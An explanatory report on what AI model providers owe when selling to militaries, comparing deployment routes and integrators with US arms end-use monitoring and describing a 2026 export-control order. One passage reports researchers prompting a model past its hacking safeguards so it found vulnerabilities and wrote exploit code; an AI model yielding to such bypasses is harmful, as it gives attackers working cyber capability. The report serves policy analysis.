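# What AI Model Providers Owe When They Sell to Militaries and Security Services

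## How AI models reach military customers, and where obligations could come from

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy general-purpose AI models from the same companies that sell them to offices and programmers. These are mostly large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, which take in text and often images and produce text, code or instructions to other software. The model provider is the company that trains such a model and licenses it or gives access to it. Providers usually attach an acceptable-use policy (some call it a usage policy), a contractual list of what customers may not do with the model.

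The arms trade has long dealt with the questions of what a supplier to the military must check before a sale, when it must refuse, what it must watch for afterwards, and what it is responsible for if the customer does harm. Its answers start from the end use of a shipment, meaning what the item is finally used for, and the end user, meaning who finally uses it. Both can be hard to establish for an AI model, because one model does many jobs and the provider often cannot see which job it is doing.

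### What militaries do with the models

Much of the use is office work. The US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) runs GenAI.mil, a platform where soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can put questions to commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have since joined, and that the platform is open to three million people. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that a senior official had counted more than two million users in a week.

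How deep that use goes is less clear. In May 2026 the War Department said its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. Four months later an official with access to the platform said "I can't build agents" there, and described getting far more done with a private Claude subscription at home (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

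Uses closer to combat matter more for a supplier's obligations. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, a data-integration company, builds for the US military. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it in detail in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and written intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models, which are older and narrower than language models, draw a box around each possible target. In the same program, an officer can select a target, compare nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result.

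Alongside this, the language model answers questions in plain language, reads documents that users upload, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. Until 2026 that model was Claude. Press reports say the US also used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in capturing Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro early that year. CSIS considers it possible that AI agents write some of Maven's own software, but neither the government nor its contractors have publicly confirmed it.

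Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. A colleague of Stanley's said the system had over 100,000 users, twice the January number. These figures come from officials who were promoting Maven, and they cover the whole system, so they reveal little about the language model's share of the work. One anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That claim is suggestive, but outsiders can't check it.

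Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven also differ. A source familiar with the work told CBS News, for *How the military is using AI in war*, that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, that people ran the targeting process, and that Anthropic's terms required a human to make any decision on a target. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders using Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets that met chosen criteria, such as radar stations. These accounts can both be true, because summaries of enough reports, sorted by type of site, form a target list, and a human may still make every decision on it.

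### Four deployment routes

What a provider can know or do about any of this depends first on the deployment route, meaning how the model reaches the customer. Who holds the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, matters most, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who holds the logs | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
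| Provider's own service | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Cloud account | Cloud company runs a copy | Customer and cloud company, depending on settings; for some models the provider too | Cloud company; the provider only through its agreement with the cloud company |
| Classified network | Usually the government, its contractor or a cleared cloud company | Usually the government or its contractor | Usually the government or its contractor |
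| Downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep any | Whoever runs the copy |

A provider has the most control when customers use its own service, because requests go to computers it controls, the model's weights stay there, and it can close an account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Department of War over the department's decision to blacklist it. Government customers can also run into a commercial model's limits. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to sort out the agency's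 access.

A customer can reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs the model and bills the customer. The settings then determine what the model's provider can see. AWS's *Data retention* page lists one mode in which AWS neither durably stores requests and answers nor shares them with the provider. In another mode, AWS may store this data and share it with the provider, and some models are available only to customers who accept this. A provider can therefore make such sharing a condition of using its model, though a customer who objects can choose a different one.

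A provider may hand over a copy of its model for use on a classified network, a government system closed to the public internet, and then be unable to see how it is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this had happened with Claude. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything. The court called the policy on military use "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had an interest in showing that it lacked control, since the department had accused it of being able to sabotage operations. But the department conceded the point despite having every reason to contest the evidence, so these facts are better established than most of what companies publish about their military work.

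The classified route can work differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. The software includes usage classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and flag or block those that appear to break the rules. OpenAI published this description the day after the deal, to defend the agreement. It does not say there who keeps the logs or whether it could stop a request in the middle of an operation.

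Some providers publish their model's weights for anyone to download, which leaves them no service to withdraw. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the provider has no technical means of detecting a breach. The downloaded model keeps any refusals the provider trained into it, but a customer with enough skill and computing power can train them out.

### What an integrator changes

Military customers often get an AI model through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system and supplies that system to the military. Palantir filled this role for Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies began using the model through a partnership with Palantir in November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Other Anthropic customers build Claude into products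 they sell to the government.

When a provider sells through an integrator, there are at least two contracts, one between the provider and the integrator and one between the integrator and the military. The acceptable-use policy is part of the first. In Anthropic's case, the companies whose platforms carried Claude to the department agreed to the policy, and Emil Michael, a senior official, wrote in the memo justifying the blacklisting that Anthropic's terms were in its contract with "our Prime contractor". A provider may also have a direct agreement with the military, as Anthropic did from July 2025. Without one, the military, which decides how to use the model, has agreed to the restrictions only if the integrator copied them into its own contract with the military.

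The provider hears about the customer's use of the model through the same chain, if at all. The integrator may have engineers working beside the users while the provider has a sales contact at the integrator.

An integrator can also swap one model for another, which weakens a provider's threat to withdraw. In October 2026, Palantir's technology chief said that Anthropic's model at the Pentagon had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had told Vincent and other reporters in September that the Maven work moved over "months ago". Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, and Michael had stressed earlier in the year how much work it takes to fit a new model into classified systems. Even so, if a customer can replace a supplier's product in months, the supplier has leverage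 only for those months. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want militaries to design their systems so that every supplier's model is replaceable and no vendor's policy or withdrawal can narrow what a state may decide to do.

### Four sources of obligation

A provider's duties in a military sale could come from contract, export law, due diligence standards, or civil and criminal liability. These sources differ in whom they protect and who can enforce them.

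Contract is the source of obligation companies talk about most, and it mainly gives the provider rights. An acceptable-use policy sets limits on what the customer may do. If the customer breaks them, the provider may end the agreement, which is the remedy OpenAI names for its own. The policy does not by itself oblige the provider to look for breaches, and people harmed in a strike ordinarily cannot enforce it because they are not parties to the contract. A contract can also remove the provider's grounds for objecting. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the provider's own policy. Since January 2026, the Department of War has had a standing instruction to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

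States impose export law, which applies when controlled goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. It can require a licence, a declaration of end use and end user, and sometimes an end-use check, which is any step before or after delivery to establish who really has the item and what they do with it. Breaches can bring fines or prison. But a sale to the provider's own government is usually not an export. When an American company supplies a model to the Department of War, arms-export rules do not apply directly to the sale, though they may apply later if somebody passes the system to an ally. So although end-use checks are most established in export law, that law largely does not cover the sales behind the Anthropic dispute, or the agreements for classified networks that eight American companies had reached with the department by May 2026.

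The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies whoever their customers are, at home or abroad. They call for human rights due diligence, which means continually finding, preventing and accounting for harm linked to the company's business. But the principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them breaks no law unless a state has written a similar duty into its statutes.

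Liability applies after harm has occurred, when victims may sue for damages or a prosecutor may bring charges. The usual theory against a supplier is complicity, legal responsibility for helping another party commit a wrong. A supplier can be liable without having a contract with the victim, and selling domestically is not in itself a defence. The difficulty is proving the supplier's state of mind. Some courts and statutes require proof that it knew what the customer would do, while others require proof that it meant to help. A provider that never sees the customer's prompts can readily deny both, which gives it an awkward incentive not to look at them.

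### An invented sale

In a hypothetical sale, a provider licenses its model to an integrator, which builds it into an intelligence system and sells the system to another country's defence ministry. The paperwork gives the end use as "summarising intelligence reports". Some months later, the ministry starts using the system to draw up target lists.

This example is hypothetical, but the arrangement is fairly ordinary. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users, though it does not say which language models, if any, they get with it.

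A military customer can put a model to a new use without a new shipment. An officer might ask it one day for a summary of the reports on one district, and the next day for a list of every building in them with a link to an armed group, ranked by confidence. In the arms trade, diversion means the transfer of an item to an unauthorised user or its use for an unauthorised purpose. The ministry here is the named end user, so the second request could count as diversion only if the use was unauthorised. That depends on how the authorised use was worded, since a ministry lawyer could argue that a ranked list of buildings is a summary of the reports.

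Because the sale crosses a border, export law may apply if the model counts as a controlled item. The ministry's contract is with the integrator, so the provider may have no promise to enforce. Under due diligence, the question would be whether the provider should have expected this use before it signed. After Maven, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a shift from summaries to targets. The evidence of what the provider knew depends heavily on how the ministry accesses the model. If the officer's requests had gone through the provider's own service, its logs might contain the Tuesday question, but on the ministry's closed network the provider might first hear of it from a journalist.

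## How the United States checks the use of the arms it exports

If the invented sale were of a missile, the US government would have a procedure for checking on the buyer. Under American law, a foreign buyer breaks the terms of an arms sale by using an item for an unauthorised purpose, passing it to an unauthorised recipient, or failing to keep it secure. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, says the government must run a monitoring programme that, as far as practicable, gives "reasonable assurance" of compliance on all three counts.

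The United States runs two programmes to check how buyers use the arms it exports. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers commercial sales, in which an American company sells directly to a foreign buyer under an export licence. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers government-to-government sales, in which the US government signs the agreement with the buyer.

### Before the weapon ships

The paperwork starts with an end-user certificate, which *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) defines as an official document in which the importing state identifies the final state user of the goods. It often includes promises about use and resale. For commercial sales of what US rules call "significant military equipment", the American version is Form DSP-83. Under the regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile), the State Department issues no licence until it has the form completed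 by the applicant, by the foreign company or agency receiving the goods, and by the foreign end user. The two foreign parties promise not to resell the equipment or move it out of the named country without the department's written approval. In a government-to-government sale, a letter of offer and acceptance contains similar terms.

A certificate is worth little unless officials check that its signature and stamp are genuine and that its contents are true, since a real official can sign a false statement. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 end-use documents connected with arms that were later diverted. As Domit and colleagues report, nearly half of the certificates had no unique reference number, and only 14 of the documents gave the exporter's full details. Some named the end user only as "government". These documents show that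 licensing officials sometimes accept very poor paperwork, but not how common such gaps are in ordinary sales, because all 75 came from diverted transfers. In one case, a European state approved an ammunition export on a certificate with the broker's name blacked out, and the ammunition later turned up with an armed group in Sudan.

Blue Lantern officials can check the buyer before granting a licence, between licence and shipment, or after delivery. They ask whether the buyer exists, whether it really placed the order and whether it can store the goods safely. To help choose cases, the State Department compares the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the latest annual figures, for fiscal year 2025. According to that summary, officials began more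 than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27 percent had an unfavourable result, down from more than one-third the year before.

Officials pick many of the cases because something looks suspicious, so these percentages depend on what they choose to check and don't measure how often American weapons are diverted. The most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, followed by damaging information about a foreign party and failure to confirm an order or delivery. In nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Misuse of a weapon is not among the leading causes that the firm lists. An unfavourable check can lead the department to deny a licence, remove a party from it, add a name to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

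### The delivery record and the visit

Golden Sentry keeps its most detailed records for sensitive items, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs the programme, places these items under "enhanced" monitoring. The US military branch supplying an item sends its serial number to be entered in a central database. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) requires the branch, with some exceptions, to certify the buyer's storage site before the transfer. US officials stationed in the country then inspect the storage and count the items by serial number every year. One official told GAO that he or she always checks the seals on missile containers and, if a seal is broken, examines the missile for tampering.

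Everything else gets much lighter "routine" monitoring. Officials in each country must check at least one American-supplied item per quarter, which they do during other duties. On one visit, they watched helicopters undergoing maintenance and then filled in a form recording no violation. Casual checks can still reveal possible violations. One official noticed markings on vehicles suggesting that the buyer had given them to a unit the US had not approved.

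War makes it difficult even to count the weapons. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that serial-number inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive equipment in Ukraine as of June 2023, or 59 percent. Its *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the overdue share had fallen to 12 percent, worth about $200 million, by May 2024. An overdue inventory means that nobody has confirmed on time where a weapon is, not that the weapon is missing. Much of the improvement came from letting Ukrainian forces count the weapons themselves, so the lower figure also depends more on Ukraine's own reporting.

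Weapons that reached Ukraine through another country were harder to track. The database held no inventory data for 30 percent of the sensitive items that allies had passed on. The State Department and the Pentagon had no process for telling US officials in the sending country and in Ukraine that a transfer had been approved. A model provider that sells through an integrator could easily face the same problem.

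Noury (2025), in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, reports the inspector general's finding that the Pentagon had records for 44 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Officials also could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already sent much of the equipment into operations.

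### Possession is easier to check than use

Even a complete inventory doesn't show what the buyer did with a weapon before putting it back in storage. Golden Sentry verifies that recipients still have their equipment and are protecting it. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of equipment given to El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, reports that Pentagon officials said the program was not designed to verify how recipients use equipment. Daniel Erickson, a Pentagon official, wrote in a reply quoted by The Washington Times (2022) that monitoring visits "do not include observation of the recipient's operational use". US staff were therefore unlikely to see any misuse.

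The Guatemalan case involved Jeeps that the Pentagon had supplied. The department concluded that Guatemalan officials had once used them to intimidate US embassy staff. That misuse was obvious to American officials because they were its targets. But neither the Pentagon nor the State Department recorded most of the allegations about the Jeeps, because neither had a policy for doing so.

Between fiscal years 2015 and 2021 the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mostly equipment and services the two countries bought. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) found that the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any possible unauthorised use of American equipment, despite several reports that Saudi and Emirati airstrikes in Yemen had caused extensive civilian harm. The department disputed this and said it had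 supplied documents showing oversight, but the auditors did not change their conclusion. Officials at US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, explained that they did not know how American staff in the two countries could find out what the weapons had been used against, according to WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022).

The State Department has since adopted a procedure for examining reports that American-supplied weapons harmed civilians. This is an improvement, but the procedure starts with a report, so someone outside the programme usually has to notice the harm first. By February 2026, the Pentagon had not met the auditors' request for guidance to its own staff.

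That month President Trump ordered the government to set clear criteria for enhanced monitoring and to cut back what the Federal Register's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) calls the "onerous" process for approving transfers to third parties. DSCA issued the criteria in May. They cover the loss of secret technology, the loss of encryption equipment, and the danger of small, easily hidden weapons reaching terrorists or saboteurs. All of them concern an item getting into the wrong hands, so they would not cover a buyer who keeps its missiles secure but fires them at the wrong people.

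### What happens after a breach

If the President or Congress finds that a buyer has substantially violated its agreement, US law bars further sales and deliveries, with some exceptions, until the President determines that the violation has stopped. Very few cases come close to such a ban. By February 2025 the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 possible violations, most of them reported since 2019. GAO found that in the same period the State Department reported three violations to Congress and judged none of them substantial. Investigations of 53 incidents remained open, and the department had first heard about 23 of them more than three years earlier.

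The auditors also examined twelve incidents in twelve countries. US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. This suggests that an open investigation rarely holds up a sale. It does not show that Washington rewarded proven misconduct, because the auditors picked the incidents to illustrate different kinds of problem and most had not led to a confirmed violation. According to Vote Smart's *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*, the Pentagon told a group of senators that since 2012 the State Department had never told it to pause, reduce or cancel a government-to-government sale because of an investigation into misuse. The State Department has acted over other kinds of breach, and in one case it paused security assistance after an unauthorised transfer.

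One of the twelve incidents is directly relevant to AI models. DSCA had reported that a foreign partner might be using an American-supplied aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation, because the sale agreement didn't clearly state what the buyer could do with the aircraft. The department told the embassy to get the terms clarified.

Sweden's experience suggests that a buyer's importance can also affect how a supplier responds when weapons are diverted. *End-Use Controls* (Bromley 2015) compares two cases. After anti-tank weapons sold to Venezuela turned up with Colombian guerrillas, Sweden suspended arms exports to Venezuela. After recoilless rifles sold to India turned up with Myanmar's army, Sweden investigated, but exports to India apparently continued. Bromley points out that India was a much more promising customer. But India had also cooperated with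 the inquiry, and its weapons had gone to another state rather than a rebel group, so commercial interest is a plausible explanation but not the only one.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and on-site inspections

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets international rules for arms exports. Under Article 6, a state may not approve a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, among other harms. If the risk remains "overriding" after the state considers ways to reduce it, the state must refuse. Article 11 requires states to take measures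 to prevent arms from being diverted.

Articles 6 and 7 therefore concern how arms are used, but they apply mainly when a state decides whether to approve an export. If the state later learns new information, Article 7 only encourages it to reassess. Both articles bind states and place no duties directly on the companies that make the weapons. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 it announced that it did not intend to join.

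The treaty's categories don't include AI models. They range from battle tanks and warships to small arms, and separate provisions cover ammunition and parts and components. A lawyer might argue that a model built into a missile is a component, but that argument would be much harder to make for a program that summarises intelligence reports.

Germany and Switzerland require more than paperwork from some buyers, who must agree to on-site inspections as a condition of sale. Officials then check that the weapons are still with the authorised user. Sweden sometimes asked for a similar right, but Bromley notes that it never had the staff and money to use it systematically, and it appears to have dropped the clause. Support for such checks has since grown. According to Domit and colleagues, the European Union told its members in April 2025 to approve arms exports only on "reliable prior knowledge"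 of their end use, and said that they may require buyers to accept verification. An inspection is stronger evidence than a signed promise, but it still mostly shows where a weapon is.

### The invented sale, step by step

Suppose a government applied the same steps to the model in the hypothetical sale, which a foreign defence ministry bought through an integrator for "summarising intelligence reports".

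| Step | A shipment of missiles | The model on the ministry's closed network |
|---|---|---|
| End-user certificate | Names the ministry and the number of missiles, and bars resale | Can name the ministry and the permitted tasks; a quantity means little because the ministry can copy the file |
| Pre-licence check | Confirms that the buyer is real and has safe storage | Works in much the same way; officials can also ask what the integrator is building |
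| Delivery record | Lists each missile's serial number | Can identify the model, but exact copies look the same |
| Post-delivery visit | Inspectors count missiles and examine seals | Inspectors can examine servers and, if the system keeps them, logs of requests |
| Sanction | No more missiles, spare parts or support | No more updates or support; the installed copy keeps running |

The check before the sale carries over best, because a buyer's honesty about who it is hardly depends on the product. Officials could also look at the integrator's design. If the "summarising" system will feed its results into the software commanders use to choose targets, officials would have good reason to ask questions while the seller can still refuse.

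A certificate for a language model needs much more careful wording than one for a missile. The ministry's argument that a ranked list of buildings is a kind of summary resembles the problem with the aircraft, where vague terms left the State Department with no violation to enforce. A better certificate would bar the ministry from using the model to select or rank people or places for attack. It could also borrow a rule from the arms trade. According to DoD OIG, buyers of American weapons need the State Department's written consent to change the end use, unless the original agreement already allows it. Under a similar rule, the ministry would have to ask before moving from summaries to target lists. Some disputes over wording would remain, because nobody could list every task a language model can do.

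Serial numbers would work even less well for AI models. An annual count of missiles works because a missile can't be in two bunkers at once. An inspector who finds the model on the ministry's server can't rule out a second copy at the interior ministry. A digital fingerprint of the file can't serve as a serial number, because exact copies share the same fingerprint and a small change to the weights produces a different one. The provider could give each customer a slightly different version, which would help trace a known leak to its source but wouldn't reveal how many copies exist. Inspectors might do better to count the servers, which do have serial numbers, though they would find only the ones the ministry showed them.

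A missile is also used only once, while one copy of a model can answer millions of requests for different purposes. The single "end use" on a certificate therefore poorly describes what the ministry has bought.

A model's use can be much easier to check than a rifle's because the system running the model can log every request and answer. In the invented sale, the log could show that the officer moved from requesting summaries to requesting a ranked list of buildings. Central Command's officials had no idea how to get that kind of evidence for Yemen. Bromley describes technology with a similar purpose that tracks a weapon's location, controls who can use it or even disables it remotely. In 2015 he found that only the United States had used such technology to improve its end-use controls, and that critics doubted how well it worked. When a model runs on the provider's own service, comparable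 controls are ordinary features of the product.

On the ministry's closed network, however, the ministry or its integrator would control the log and could switch it off or delete entries. Even a complete, unaltered log would show only what an officer asked, not what the armed forces did next. The ministry would also have strong reasons to refuse access, because its requests would reveal its intelligence sources and possible targets. An inspector might agree to read only a sample on the ministry's premises and take nothing away. That would be more intrusive than counting missiles, but it would come much closer to checking how the ministry uses the model.

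### Who would do the inspecting

In the American arms trade, a company may have to sign forms and keep records, but government officials carry out the end-use checks. Under Golden Sentry, these officials work from US diplomatic posts, and the buyer must accept monitoring under its agreement with the US government. An AI provider has no diplomatic posts and usually no right to enter a foreign ministry. In the invented sale, it also has no contract with the ministry.

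Official inspectors have conflicts of interest too. The officials who conduct Golden Sentry checks also manage arms-transfer programmes and relations with the buyer's military. One Pentagon official told GAO that these officials might keep quiet about poorly secured night-vision devices to avoid harming the relationship. In an audit of firearms exports, GAO found that Commerce Department staff could promote American products to a foreign distributor and later be asked to check that distributor. A provider inspecting its own customer would have a stronger reason to overlook problems, because it could lose the contract over a bad finding.

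The integrator would have a better view of what the ministry is doing, but it too depends on the sale. An independent auditor with security clearance might be more credible, if the ministry agreed to admit one. Self-reporting is the cheapest option, and it improved the inventories in Ukraine. But a Ukrainian unit that reports its missile count reveals little about how it fights. A ministry that reports its own target requests could be revealing evidence of a breach.

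The exporting state is best placed to inspect how a foreign buyer uses a model, because it can make access a condition of the export licence and refuse later licences if the buyer does not comply. It could do this only if it treated the model as a controlled export. When the Department of War buys a model for its own forces, the government that inspects foreign buyers is itself the customer, and neither Blue Lantern nor Golden Sentry applies. Any outside check would then have to come from Congress, the courts, an inspector general or the provider's contract.

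## US export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government treated an AI model as a controlled export. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first time the government had used export law to control access to a running model. No army was buying the models, but the order is relevant to military sales because export law contains most of the customer checks that an American provider is already legally required to make.

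### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partner organisations could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got round its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

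After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he required an "individually-validated license" for any export of the two models and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

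The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named models that others could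 test. The officials described the danger without giving test results.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos to approved organisations and their foreign employees, writing that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable's users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new usage classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

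An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes, so the court did not decide whether the order was lawful.

### Lists, end uses and letters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations. These mainly cover "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter may need a licence for any of three reasons.

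The simplest reason an export needs a licence is that the item is on the Commerce Control List, though the requirement also depends on the entry and the destination. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to the list. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, according to JD Supra. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the entry until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The entry was therefore still on the list, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and he did not rely on it.

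Other items need a licence because of who will use them or for what purpose. Lawyers call these rules catch-all controls because they can apply to items on no list. Section 744.22 of the regulations requires a licence for any item the regulations cover if the exporter knows it is going to a military-intelligence user in China, Russia, Iran or one of a few other countries, or is intended for certain uses that support such an organisation. A neighbouring section covers ordinary military users, again only in particular countries.

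The third way is an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. After that, the company can no longer say it did not know of the risk. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The letters often come before a public rule on the same subject.

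Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of this kind, but far broader. He relied partly on section 744.22. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited the danger that military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern would deploy the models. That danger would ordinarily justify a licence requirement for those countries, but Lutnick imposed one for every foreign person, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

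His other legal basis was a 2018 statute that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He was talking about how "is informed" letters work in general, so his answer doesn't fully settle the question about the statute.

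Kessler also said AI companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the president's June order on AI. That order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, but Kessler's remark makes it hard to call the arrangement entirely voluntary.

### What an exporter must know, and what it must ask

The catch-all rules depend heavily on how the regulations define "knowledge". An exporter has knowledge if it is certain, or aware of a high probability, that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer awareness of a high probability if the exporter consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them.

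BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lists red flags, which are signs that an item may be going to an improper user, use or destination. For example, a buyer may refuse to discuss the end use or order a product that makes no sense for its business. A small travel agency would raise both red flags if it wanted a language model installed on an isolated server and adapted to read radar reports, but would not explain why. The provider would then have to ask questions and evaluate the answers critically. If doubts remained, it should not go ahead without consulting BIS or applying for a licence.

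If there are no red flags, the guidance lets the exporter rely on what the customer tells it. The exporter has no general duty to investigate, so its obligation is much weaker than the continuing human rights due diligence that the United Nations asks of companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 also included a red flag for providers of computing services: helping to train a model large enough to fall under the new list entry for a company based in certain countries. The red flag lost its basis when the government removed the entry.

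A supplier may prefer not to know what its customer does, which complicates liability. Export law addresses this problem through BIS guidance, which tells exporters not to "self-blind". For instance, a company may not instruct its sales staff to stop customers from mentioning the end use. The guidance would also cover a provider that turned off its logs for fear of what they might show. It is less clear that it would cover one that installed a model on a ministry's closed network, because the guidance concerns information that reaches a company in the normal course of business, and very little does from a closed network. Press reports could still matter. If the provider later sends the ministry an updated model, that is a new transfer, and by then the provider may know more than it did at the first.

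### When using a model counts as an export

Sending model weights to a foreign customer is easy to classify as an export, because a file crosses the border. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law. Weights that a company has published for anyone to download are treated differently, because the regulations largely exclude published software.

Remote access to a model is much harder to treat as an export. When someone in Paris uses a model on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in the law. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill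 that would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill was still pending when Lutnick acted as though he could already regulate it.

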